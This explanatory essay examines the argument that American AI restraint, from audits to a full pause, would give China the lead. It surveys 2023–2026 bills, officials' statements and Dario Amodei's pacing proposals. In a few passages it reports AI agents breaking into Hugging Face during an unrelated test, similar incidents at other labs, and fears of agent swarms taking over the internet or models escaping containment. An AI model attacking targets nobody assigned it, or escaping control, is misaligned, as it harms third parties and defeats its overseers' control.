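# The argument that AI restraint would hand the advantage to China

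## What restraint means and how AI capability is built

Since 2023, American opponents of limits on artificial intelligence have argued that China would not slow down, so the United States would only lose its lead by accepting limits. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the best-known call for a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, and its page now shows 31,810 signatures. The page is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives the signing date as 29 March.

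Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, responded the same Wednesday. He said in Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems* that unless China showed evidence that it would pause too, the United States would be holding itself back for six months while China did not. He thought this could cause a "six months to a year disadvantage" and doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on foreign competitors.

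The two sides were closer than this sounds. The signatories had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Rounds wanted proof that China would stop, which is much the same condition. They differed over what to do if that condition is not met. The letter does not address this case, while Rounds wanted to continue development. It therefore matters a lot whether a proposal is for unilateral restraint, which one country or company accepts alone, or for mutual restraint, which rivals accept together.

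Much also depends on what the proposal would restrain. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Fox News that "arbitrarily halting development" would solve little, because adversaries would continue. Three years later he co-sponsored a bill that would put the largest AI developers under independent oversight. These positions are compatible, and many people oppose a unilateral halt without rejecting all safety rules.

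### Kinds of restraint

Restraint means any policy or company decision that limits or delays AI development for safety. Most of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time. The measures range from filing a report to shutting down a training run, and can usefully be sorted by what they act on.

Reporting and testing duties leave a developer free to build what it likes, provided that it discloses what it is doing and lets outsiders check. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, consists mostly of such duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), developers would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models for safety. A summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan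 (2026) adds that the very largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. States can impose similar duties. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, wants companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The federal government can also make agency reviews voluntary, as it did for new frontier models in a 2026 executive order that Mollenkamp describes.

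Security duties deal with what happens to a model once it exists. Some protect it from thieves and some make sure that its owner stays in control of it. The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to act, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Another House bill would have the federal standards institute, NIST, write security standards for organisations that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Companies need not wait for a law. Anthropic and OpenAI already hide their models' full reasoning from users to make the models harder to copy, as ChinaTalk notes in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

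In a release delay, a laboratory withholds a finished model from the public for longer, usually to test it, while continuing to develop the next one. A company can choose this on its own, and a government could force it by requiring approval before release. However, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 currently rules out such mandatory licensing, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

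Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. ChinaTalk points out that delaying a release does not do this, because capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory at the same rate. Pacing requires limiting what goes into the models. The limits usually proposed are on compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models, and on the use of AI systems to do AI research. The extreme form of automated research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A company could set such limits for itself, or Congress could legislate them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for regulation to "pace the frontier", as Nautilus recounts in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Crowell & Moring cite reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit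 models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards is in place.

A full pause stops the training of frontier models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would stop advanced development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules. It would also ban outright any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covers, or deploy any that were still unreleased. The Standard reports that the House and Senate versions have both gone to committee and that neither is law. An act of Congress would not bind a laboratory in Beijing, but the bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce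 Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

Real bills mix these types. The FRONTIER Act consists largely of disclosure requirements, but it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, including the company's internal use of it, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

"Pause" is also ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reviewed a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous and found that they disagreed about what the word meant. A simple pause, as in the open letter, would start immediately and last six months or so. A surgical pause would begin just before AI becomes dangerous and last only as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows. In theory, a single leading laboratory could carry it out alone. A regulatory pause would last until an agency exists that can vet new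 models, which is roughly the Sanders and Casar design. Supporters of a total stop think that even testing such systems under a regulator's supervision would be too dangerous.

There was more agreement about enforcement. Participating governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out. A working paper from October 2026, by more than two dozen researchers, relies even more on controlling chips. Two of the researchers told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing ones. The stop would last perhaps ten years.

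### What goes into a frontier model

Proposals like these focus on chips because of how developers make a model. A model starts as billions of random numbers. A computer gives it a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. The computer repeats this across an enormous body of text. The final numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model.

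All of that shifting is arithmetic, and lawmakers measure it by counting operations. The Sanders and Casar bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act starts ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* rates Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip at one petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second, in a common low-precision format. One chip would need 10^10 seconds, about 317 years, to reach the lower threshold. Ten thousand chips would reach it in under twelve days and the higher one in about four months if they ran at full speed the whole time, which no real cluster does. This is why frontier training happens in giant data centres, where a government can hope to detect it.

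Each step up in AI capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, as ChinaTalk explains. If that multiple is *k*, then *n* steps multiply the compute required by *k*^*n*. If *k* were 3, to pick a number for illustration, two steps would multiply it by 9 and four steps by 81.

The second ingredient is algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the recipe for training it. With a better recipe, developers can reach the same capability using less compute. A threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations therefore goes out of date, and the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill would require yearly adjustments. Many ideas for better recipes fail, and researchers generally find out which ones by running experiments, which also use compute.

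Data used to mean mostly text and computer code. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. For this they need "environments", which are practice tasks whose results can be scored automatically. The standard example is a programming problem with tests that the finished code must pass. Good environments take work to build, and frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest.

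AI capability also depends on talent, the researchers and engineers who decide which experiments get the chips and who keep training runs on thousands of processors from failing. Recursive self-improvement matters so much to the debate because it would change this ingredient. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a laboratory could use compute to do research directly, and that research would produce AI systems that are better at research. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

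### Why copying costs less than inventing

The first developer to reach a given capability pays the full cost of developing it, including failed experiments. Later developers can avoid much of that cost.

Rivals can skip most of the work of building a model if they get its weights. Weights are a file, and copying a file costs next to nothing. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and adapt, and they cannot recall the copies afterward. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's servers and see only the replies, so an outsider who wants the weights has to steal them.

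A model's replies are also valuable, because developers can use them to train other models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another model, usually a stronger one, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The dispute between American and Chinese laboratories is about distilling models that belong to someone else.

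Even a laboratory that never used a rival's outputs would save money by coming second. It can learn from published papers and gossip which methods work and skip the ones that don't. Training data also gets cheaper with age. In a hypothetical from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits a few months, buys the same environments and datasets for a tenth of the price, and gets the same training results. ChinaTalk calls all this "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. The more usual term is fast-following, which covers distillation, published methods, cheaper data and stolen secrets.

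Compute is the ingredient of AI capability that nobody can copy, and the US government has built its China policy around that fact. Export controls are the American and allied rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration imposed them on AI chips in October 2022 and on chipmaking equipment afterwards, according to TechTarget. The US has since both loosened and tightened its policy. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Export controls differ from restraint because they slow a rival, whereas restraint slows the country or company that adopts it. A government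 can do either without the other.

### The developers in late 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic with its Claude models, Google with Gemini, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI's latest model is GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Among Chinese developers, Tom's Hardware lists Moonshot AI, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. Tencent and Baidu belong on that list too, and both released new models in November, as Global Times reports in *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. The American companies are ahead. Analysts usually measure their lead as the number of months since the leader's models were as capable as the follower's best models are now.

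Among the most capable models, American ones tend to be closed and Chinese ones open, and the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. But there are exceptions in both countries. The American company Thinking Machines Lab recently released a small open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini. Alibaba announced in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later it offered a preview of its successor, Qwen4-Max, by subscription only, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

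Rounds's answer to the open letter has become a general argument against restraint. House Speaker Mike Johnson made that argument in September 2026, when he said that America would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves (reported in Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Others, including ChinaTalk, reply that the United States can slow down somewhat on its own, keep its lead, and use part of that lead to make AI safer. Still others argue that racing China is a mistake, or that the two countries should agree to end the race.

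## The case against restraint while China competes

Rounds and Johnson each needed only a sentence or two to say why America should not stop. Spelled out, their argument has five steps:

1. AI capability will decide much of a country's military and economic power.
2. The American lead over China is small enough to lose.
3. Restraint would slow American AI development by enough to matter.
4. China would not slow down in turn, and nobody could check a promise that it would.
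5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers that restraint would reduce.

Anyone who accepts all five steps should oppose American restraint. None of them is obviously wrong, and many people who fear AI accept most of them. But the argument fails if any one is false. If AI mattered no more to national power than smartphones did, China could lead without doing much harm to anyone else. If the United States were ten years ahead, it could stop for a year and keep most of its lead. A rule that adds a week of paperwork for a laboratory would give China little advantage, and if China verifiably stopped too, neither country would gain on the other. And someone could accept the first four steps but still want to slow down, because they think an AI that escapes human control would be worse than a Chinese lead.

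The claims about the lead assume that restraint would delay American laboratories while China carries on as before. If the United States leads by *L* months and the delay is *d* months, the lead becomes *L* − *d*. A six-month pause would cut a nine-month lead to three months and turn a four-month lead into a two-month deficit. There is some reason to doubt the assumption, because Chinese laboratories that rely on fast-following might also slow down without new American models to learn from.

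The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse requires a comparison that people often skip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restraint would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points and lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 points. Restraint would then do more harm than good only if a Chinese lead would be more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Somebody who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction will find this hard to believe. Somebody who thinks AI risk is mostly science fiction would put the second number much closer to zero, and would need only a mild dislike of a Chinese lead to reach Johnson's conclusion.

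### A narrow version and a broad one

The narrow version of the argument is that the United States should not unilaterally stop AI development or slow it by much. The broad version is that almost any mandatory safety rule helps China.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much restraint would slow AI development. A full pause obviously delays progress by a month for every month it lasts. Requiring incident reports or outside audits causes much less delay, so anyone who says these requirements would lose America the lead has to show how. The best argument that they would is that rules accumulate. Fifty states can each write their own, and an agency that starts by collecting reports can later start refusing permission.

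The narrow version has support well beyond opponents of regulation. Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive who started the September 2026 debate about pacing, accepts it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks Chinese projects could move ahead and create a significant national security risk if American companies slowed by more than their lead. Fewer people hold the broad version, and some of them hold it inconsistently.

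### 2023: the case takes shape

Rounds put the argument to three witnesses on 19 April 2023, within a month of the open letter, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. He said the "greater risk" was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". He expected AI to be the determining factor in all future competition between great powers. He asked whether other countries could even be expected to take a break, and what would happen if, while Congress worked on policy, America slowed down and its competitors did not.

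Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, answered first. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a verifiable international agreement to pause would be "close to impossible". He also doubted that the United States would know how to use a pause if it got one.

Matheny was talking about pauses, though, and he wanted substantial regulation. Minutes earlier he had called for a licensing regime that would let the government stop companies from freely sharing the most capable models and require security guarantees before anyone deployed them. He wanted democracies to keep the lead and thought guardrails would help by winning over allies. When another senator asked what kept him up at night, he named AI-designed cyber weapons and bioweapons, most likely made with models stolen from the United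 States or built with American technology. He added that the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American laboratories needed to sort out their own cybersecurity. Fox News reported the "close to impossible" answer and his support for licensing, but not his remark about the strongest argument for a pause.

His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), was more specific. He proposed that companies report any computing cluster of more than about 1,000 AI chips and any trained model with more than about 100 billion parameters (roughly, its weights). He also wanted research into controls built into chips that would prevent anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards. So the best-known expert answer to Rounds supports the narrow version of the argument and contradicts the broad one.

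Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days", other than that America had ceded the advantage to its adversary. His question points to a second difficulty: a pause may be easier to start than to end. Researchers take other jobs while they wait, or move to a country with no pause. The chips in idle data centres lose value as better ones come out. Somebody also has to decide that it is safe to resume. The open letter named a period, but the Sanders and Casar pause would depend on a new regulator, which a divided Congress could delay for years. No country has ever paused frontier AI, so all this is a forecast, but *d* in the subtraction above could easily be larger than the announced length of the pause.

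The witnesses also argued that whoever leads in AI gets to shape its rules. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, said that a country that stopped developing AI would give up its leadership on ethics and norms. Sankar pointed out that China had already said generative models must display socialist characteristics and not enable the overthrow of the state. He thought it would be a serious problem if models built under those constraints became the world's standard. This is one of the better reasons to want a lead, because it does not depend on a war or a superweapon. However, a lead only helps in this way if the country has rules to offer. Matheny drew that conclusion, saying the United States should move first on guardrails, and Sankar said he would welcome a regulatory approach.

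Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, from three Washington think tanks, opposed the pause in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to the open letter. As a precedent for cheating, they pointed out that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War and raced to develop them. If a rival can secretly break a ban it has signed, a promise from Beijing to stop training models provides little assurance unless somebody can check it. The three writers also thought existing consumer protection, civil rights and product safety laws could deal with most AI harms, with new tools to follow as actual problems arose, a position somewhere between the two versions.

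In *AI Race*, an essay for ChinaTalk, Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch gave the most careful defence of the claim about national power. They distinguish a race with a finish line, such as a marathon, from one without, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In a marathon, it does not matter who is ahead at the halfway point. They think AI is like the naval race, in which neither side could win for good and each felt it had to keep up at all times.

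Prasad and Welch worry mainly about economic growth. If AI makes one country's economy grow faster than another's, the gap between them widens exponentially. A country growing at 7 per cent a year gains about 60 per cent on a country growing at 2 per cent within a decade. They cite the economic historian Mark Harrison, who found that the Allies' larger economies eventually wore down German and Japanese forces that had started the Second World War with better equipment and tactics. They argue that even a short Chinese lead could be dangerous if Xi Jinping expected it not to last. He might then decide to move against Taiwan before the lead disappeared, much as Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they expected their position to get worse.

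Another version of this claim holds that the race has an end point, which one country could reach first. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, told the same Senate committee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that generally outperforms people, might produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example, in The Washington Times (2025), was a system so good at exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it made a devastating first strike possible.

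These two pictures support the first step equally well but have different consequences for restraint. If one weapon settles everything, only the lead on the day it arrives matters, and America can pause well before then as long as it can catch up afterwards. If the race never ends, America can win back a few lost months, and the harm depends on what China does in the meantime. Prasad and Welch suggest that Xi might act on a brief AI lead, but give no direct evidence that he thinks this way. They also make an exception if existential safety concerns become "overwhelming", so they too hold the narrow version.

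Marc Andreessen does not make that exception. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and is probably the most influential holder of the broad version. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's "single greatest risk" and proposed building as fast as possible in response. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted governments to leave companies and open-source developers alone, and objected to any rules that would protect large firms from competition because of "incorrect claims of AI risk". Andreessen thinks restraint would reduce hardly any real danger, so almost any slowdown would be too much.

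He feared China in particular. In a podcast interview that July, he said that Beijing saw AI as a means of controlling its population and was selling the same surveillance tools to other governments. He also said that his conversations in Washington changed completely once China came up. The "exact same person" who had wanted to punish technology companies would start saying that they needed to succeed (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). This change helps to explain why people began using the argument against measures much milder than a pause, though it does not make the argument any less true.

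### 2024 and 2025: from pauses to state laws

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of this argument. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, but it would not have paused development. OpenAI opposed it in an August 2024 letter, arguing that the federal government, rather than one state, should regulate frontier AI because it mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He mostly gave other reasons, chiefly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for something risky.

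OpenAI's objection was partly about who should write the rules, and a federal law with the same contents would have resolved that part. Vice President JD Vance went further in February 2025, telling an international AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That is close to the broad version of the argument. Three months later, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance's answer was a fairly tentative statement of the narrow version. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

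In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The company said the American lead was not wide and was narrowing. It asked for a voluntary federal partnership that would override state rules, partly so that China could not benefit from American companies having to comply with burdensome state laws. OpenAI used the argument about China to support this request, which had nothing to do with a pause.

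House Republicans then tried to grant something like it. In May 2025 they passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, argued that America could not beat China under fifty contradictory standards. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. The vote showed that the broad version could not pass Congress even under Republican control, but it was not a judgment on China policy, because senators had several reasons for it, including child safety and states' rights. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

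### September 2026: the replies to the call for pacing

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a long essay asking the industry to slow down together. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The resistance to restraint now came from politicians, even though several leaders of the companies it would slow were asking for it.

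Trump replied the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but named none, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). A day later, he called the warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The hoax claim is separate from the argument about China. It would make restraint pointless whatever China does, but if it is false, Trump still has to show that a Chinese lead would be worse. His claim that "whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that there will be a winner even if countries develop AI too fast.

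Johnson's statements that week were harder to reconcile. On CNN he said that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). But *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him as resisting only an "emergency moratorium", because "it's got to be done right". Two days later, while ruling out a moratorium, he said of the AI companies that "if they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, also told the laboratories that they could slow down without anyone's permission.

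If a six-month delay would hand China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies agreed to it. Johnson and Sacks could answer that if only one company slows down, its American rivals will keep going and the country will keep its lead. That is true, but Amodei was asking for all of them to slow down together. Johnson and Sacks therefore seem to object mainly to government compulsion, and the threat from China does not explain that objection very well.

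Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the strongest statements of the danger. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September, before Amodei's essay, he said that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). If he is right, almost any risk is worth taking to prevent China from pulling away. But "pull away" means a large and lasting lead, and restraint that delayed America by a few months would not produce one by itself. Bessent would need to show that a small lead grows, for instance because AI systems begin to do the research that improves them.

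Bessent does accept some restraint. On 15 September he told the House Financial Services Committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI companies liable for what they build, and he urged Congress not to exempt them (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the point a week later (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Liability can also slow AI development, because a company that has to pay for a disaster has a good reason to delay a risky release. Courts, however, impose liability after the harm has happened. FedScoop also notes that Amodei's plan asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, much less than the "blank check on liability" Bessent described.

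The rest of Bessent's plan was to outpace China. He told the committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this" and that the United States must keep its advanced chips from other countries (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). He also wanted more American open-weight models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

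### The White House Accord

The administration's alternative to pacing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Egyptian outlet Elbalad reports that he rejected the idea of new federal regulation that same week and said the Justice Department and the FBI could enforce existing laws.

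The accord fits the narrow version of the argument well, since it requires nobody to stop or slow down, but it is harder to reconcile with the broad version. If outside audits of American models helped China, they would do so whether or not the companies had volunteered. By supporting audits, Trump has in effect conceded that some independent checking is compatible with staying ahead. The FRONTIER Act would make independent audits compulsory. A company can drop a voluntary audit that proves slow or clumsy, which helps it move faster, but it can also drop one that finds something embarrassing.

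Bessent has since added a small cooperative measure. In an interview published on 3 October, he said Washington would propose an emergency notification system to Beijing, so that the two governments could warn each other about serious AI incidents before they spread, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Bessent repeated that America could not let the Chinese overtake it. Elbalad reports that he also feared Chinese models with 80 or 90 per cent of the capability of American ones could become available anywhere in the world without safeguards. This could happen even if America stayed ahead, so American speed alone would not prevent it.

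The main federal action later in the autumn was the Commerce Department's November move against rented chips, which targeted China. Congress had still not passed either of the bills that would restrain American developers most.

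## The case for keeping the lead and using part of it for safety

Some people agree with Rounds and Johnson that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but still want American laboratories to slow down. They see the American lead as time the United States can use. They think the country should protect the lead, lengthen it by keeping advanced chips and laboratory secrets out of China, and use some of the months for testing and for alignment, which is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Dario Amodei set out this position at length in two essays in the autumn of 2026.

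### What changed Amodei's mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or of cyberattacks. Looking for alignment problems in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Matheny also questioned in the Senate that year how the extra time would be used. Amodei calls current models a "gold mine" for alignment research, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

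Two developments changed his mind. Since roughly the summer of 2026, he says, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He fears that AI could advance too fast for anyone to understand and control it. Then, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that had nothing to do with attacking the company.

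Amodei's warning that a stronger swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months is harder to assess. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, and that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at his forecast. That is a fair criticism of the timeline, but agents did attack a target nobody had given them, and Amodei reports similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

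### The three steps

The first step of Amodei's plan is to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company, from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* says the evaluators would have a desk, a badge, a company laptop and the same tools as the internal risk teams. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. They could publish their findings, although Aditya Sinha notes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that the company would keep a "narrow" power to redact. Any promise to go slowly depends on this step, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a laboratory is keeping its promise. Anthropic committed to the step immediately, and OpenAI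 said it would do the same.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to CzechCrunch, Amodei would tie checkpoints to capabilities. For instance, a developer would need a certificate before going further once its model could escape ordinary containment. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked for a waiver that would let them discuss such limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

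The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Sinha describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Just below the pause is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Sinha replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

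China also limits the second step, because Amodei would have the democracies slow down by no more than their lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants to lengthen that lead by ending sales of advanced chips to China, cracking down on smuggling, and preventing unauthorised distillation.

### The November sequel

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five principles:

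1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Their models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Frontier companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier of AI.

Only the last two would directly slow anything down, and they are the ones that raise the question about China.

Amodei also answered Bessent's charge that the laboratories wanted a blank check on liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that complying with an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should mostly remain free to go further than Congress. He does not think liability alone is enough. To restrain China, he backs three chip bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

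Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says it has taken other first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, which it hopes to formalise over time. The blogger thezvi, who supports most of the plan, thinks the evaluators' access has already fallen short of what was promised. Even well-meaning laboratories have intellectual property to hide, and giving outsiders unrestricted access is expensive and annoying.

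The sequel calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first concerns China. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is reasonable because the September essay had put a full pause at the top of its ladder.

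### How long a lead America could have

Amodei's plan depends on the length of the lead. The optimistic estimate comes from *2028* (2026), a policy paper that Anthropic published in May, four months before Amodei's first essay. Anthropic grants that Chinese laboratories have talent, energy and data, but says they lack chips. It thinks they have stayed within several months of the frontier by smuggling American chips or using them in foreign data centres, and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If Washington and its allies closed both routes, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

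Anthropic expects such a lead to last because more compute also produces better algorithms, especially once AI systems do much of the research. Tighter chip controls would hinder distillation too, since a lab needs a certain amount of compute to do it well.

Anthropic illustrates the choice with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes, and China does not match a major new American capability until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing compensates by deploying them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic adds that in a close race companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate. This gives advocates of pacing a reason to want a long lead, but the paper does not propose slowing down.

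The 12-to-24-month lead is a hope that depends on certain conditions. Anthropic gives figures for China's chip shortage but doesn't show how they lead to that estimate. Washington has only partly met the conditions, since it acted against rented chips but allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. NDTV reported in September that the administration had held off on tougher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia and on sanctions over distillation. Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

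The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, also expects America to stay ahead, but by less. In its scenario, China trails by three to six months through 2028. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, and it expected little change through 2027. The lead is short despite this advantage because American companies divide the chips among themselves. If China pooled most of its chips, a single national project could have 10 per cent of the world's total, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company.

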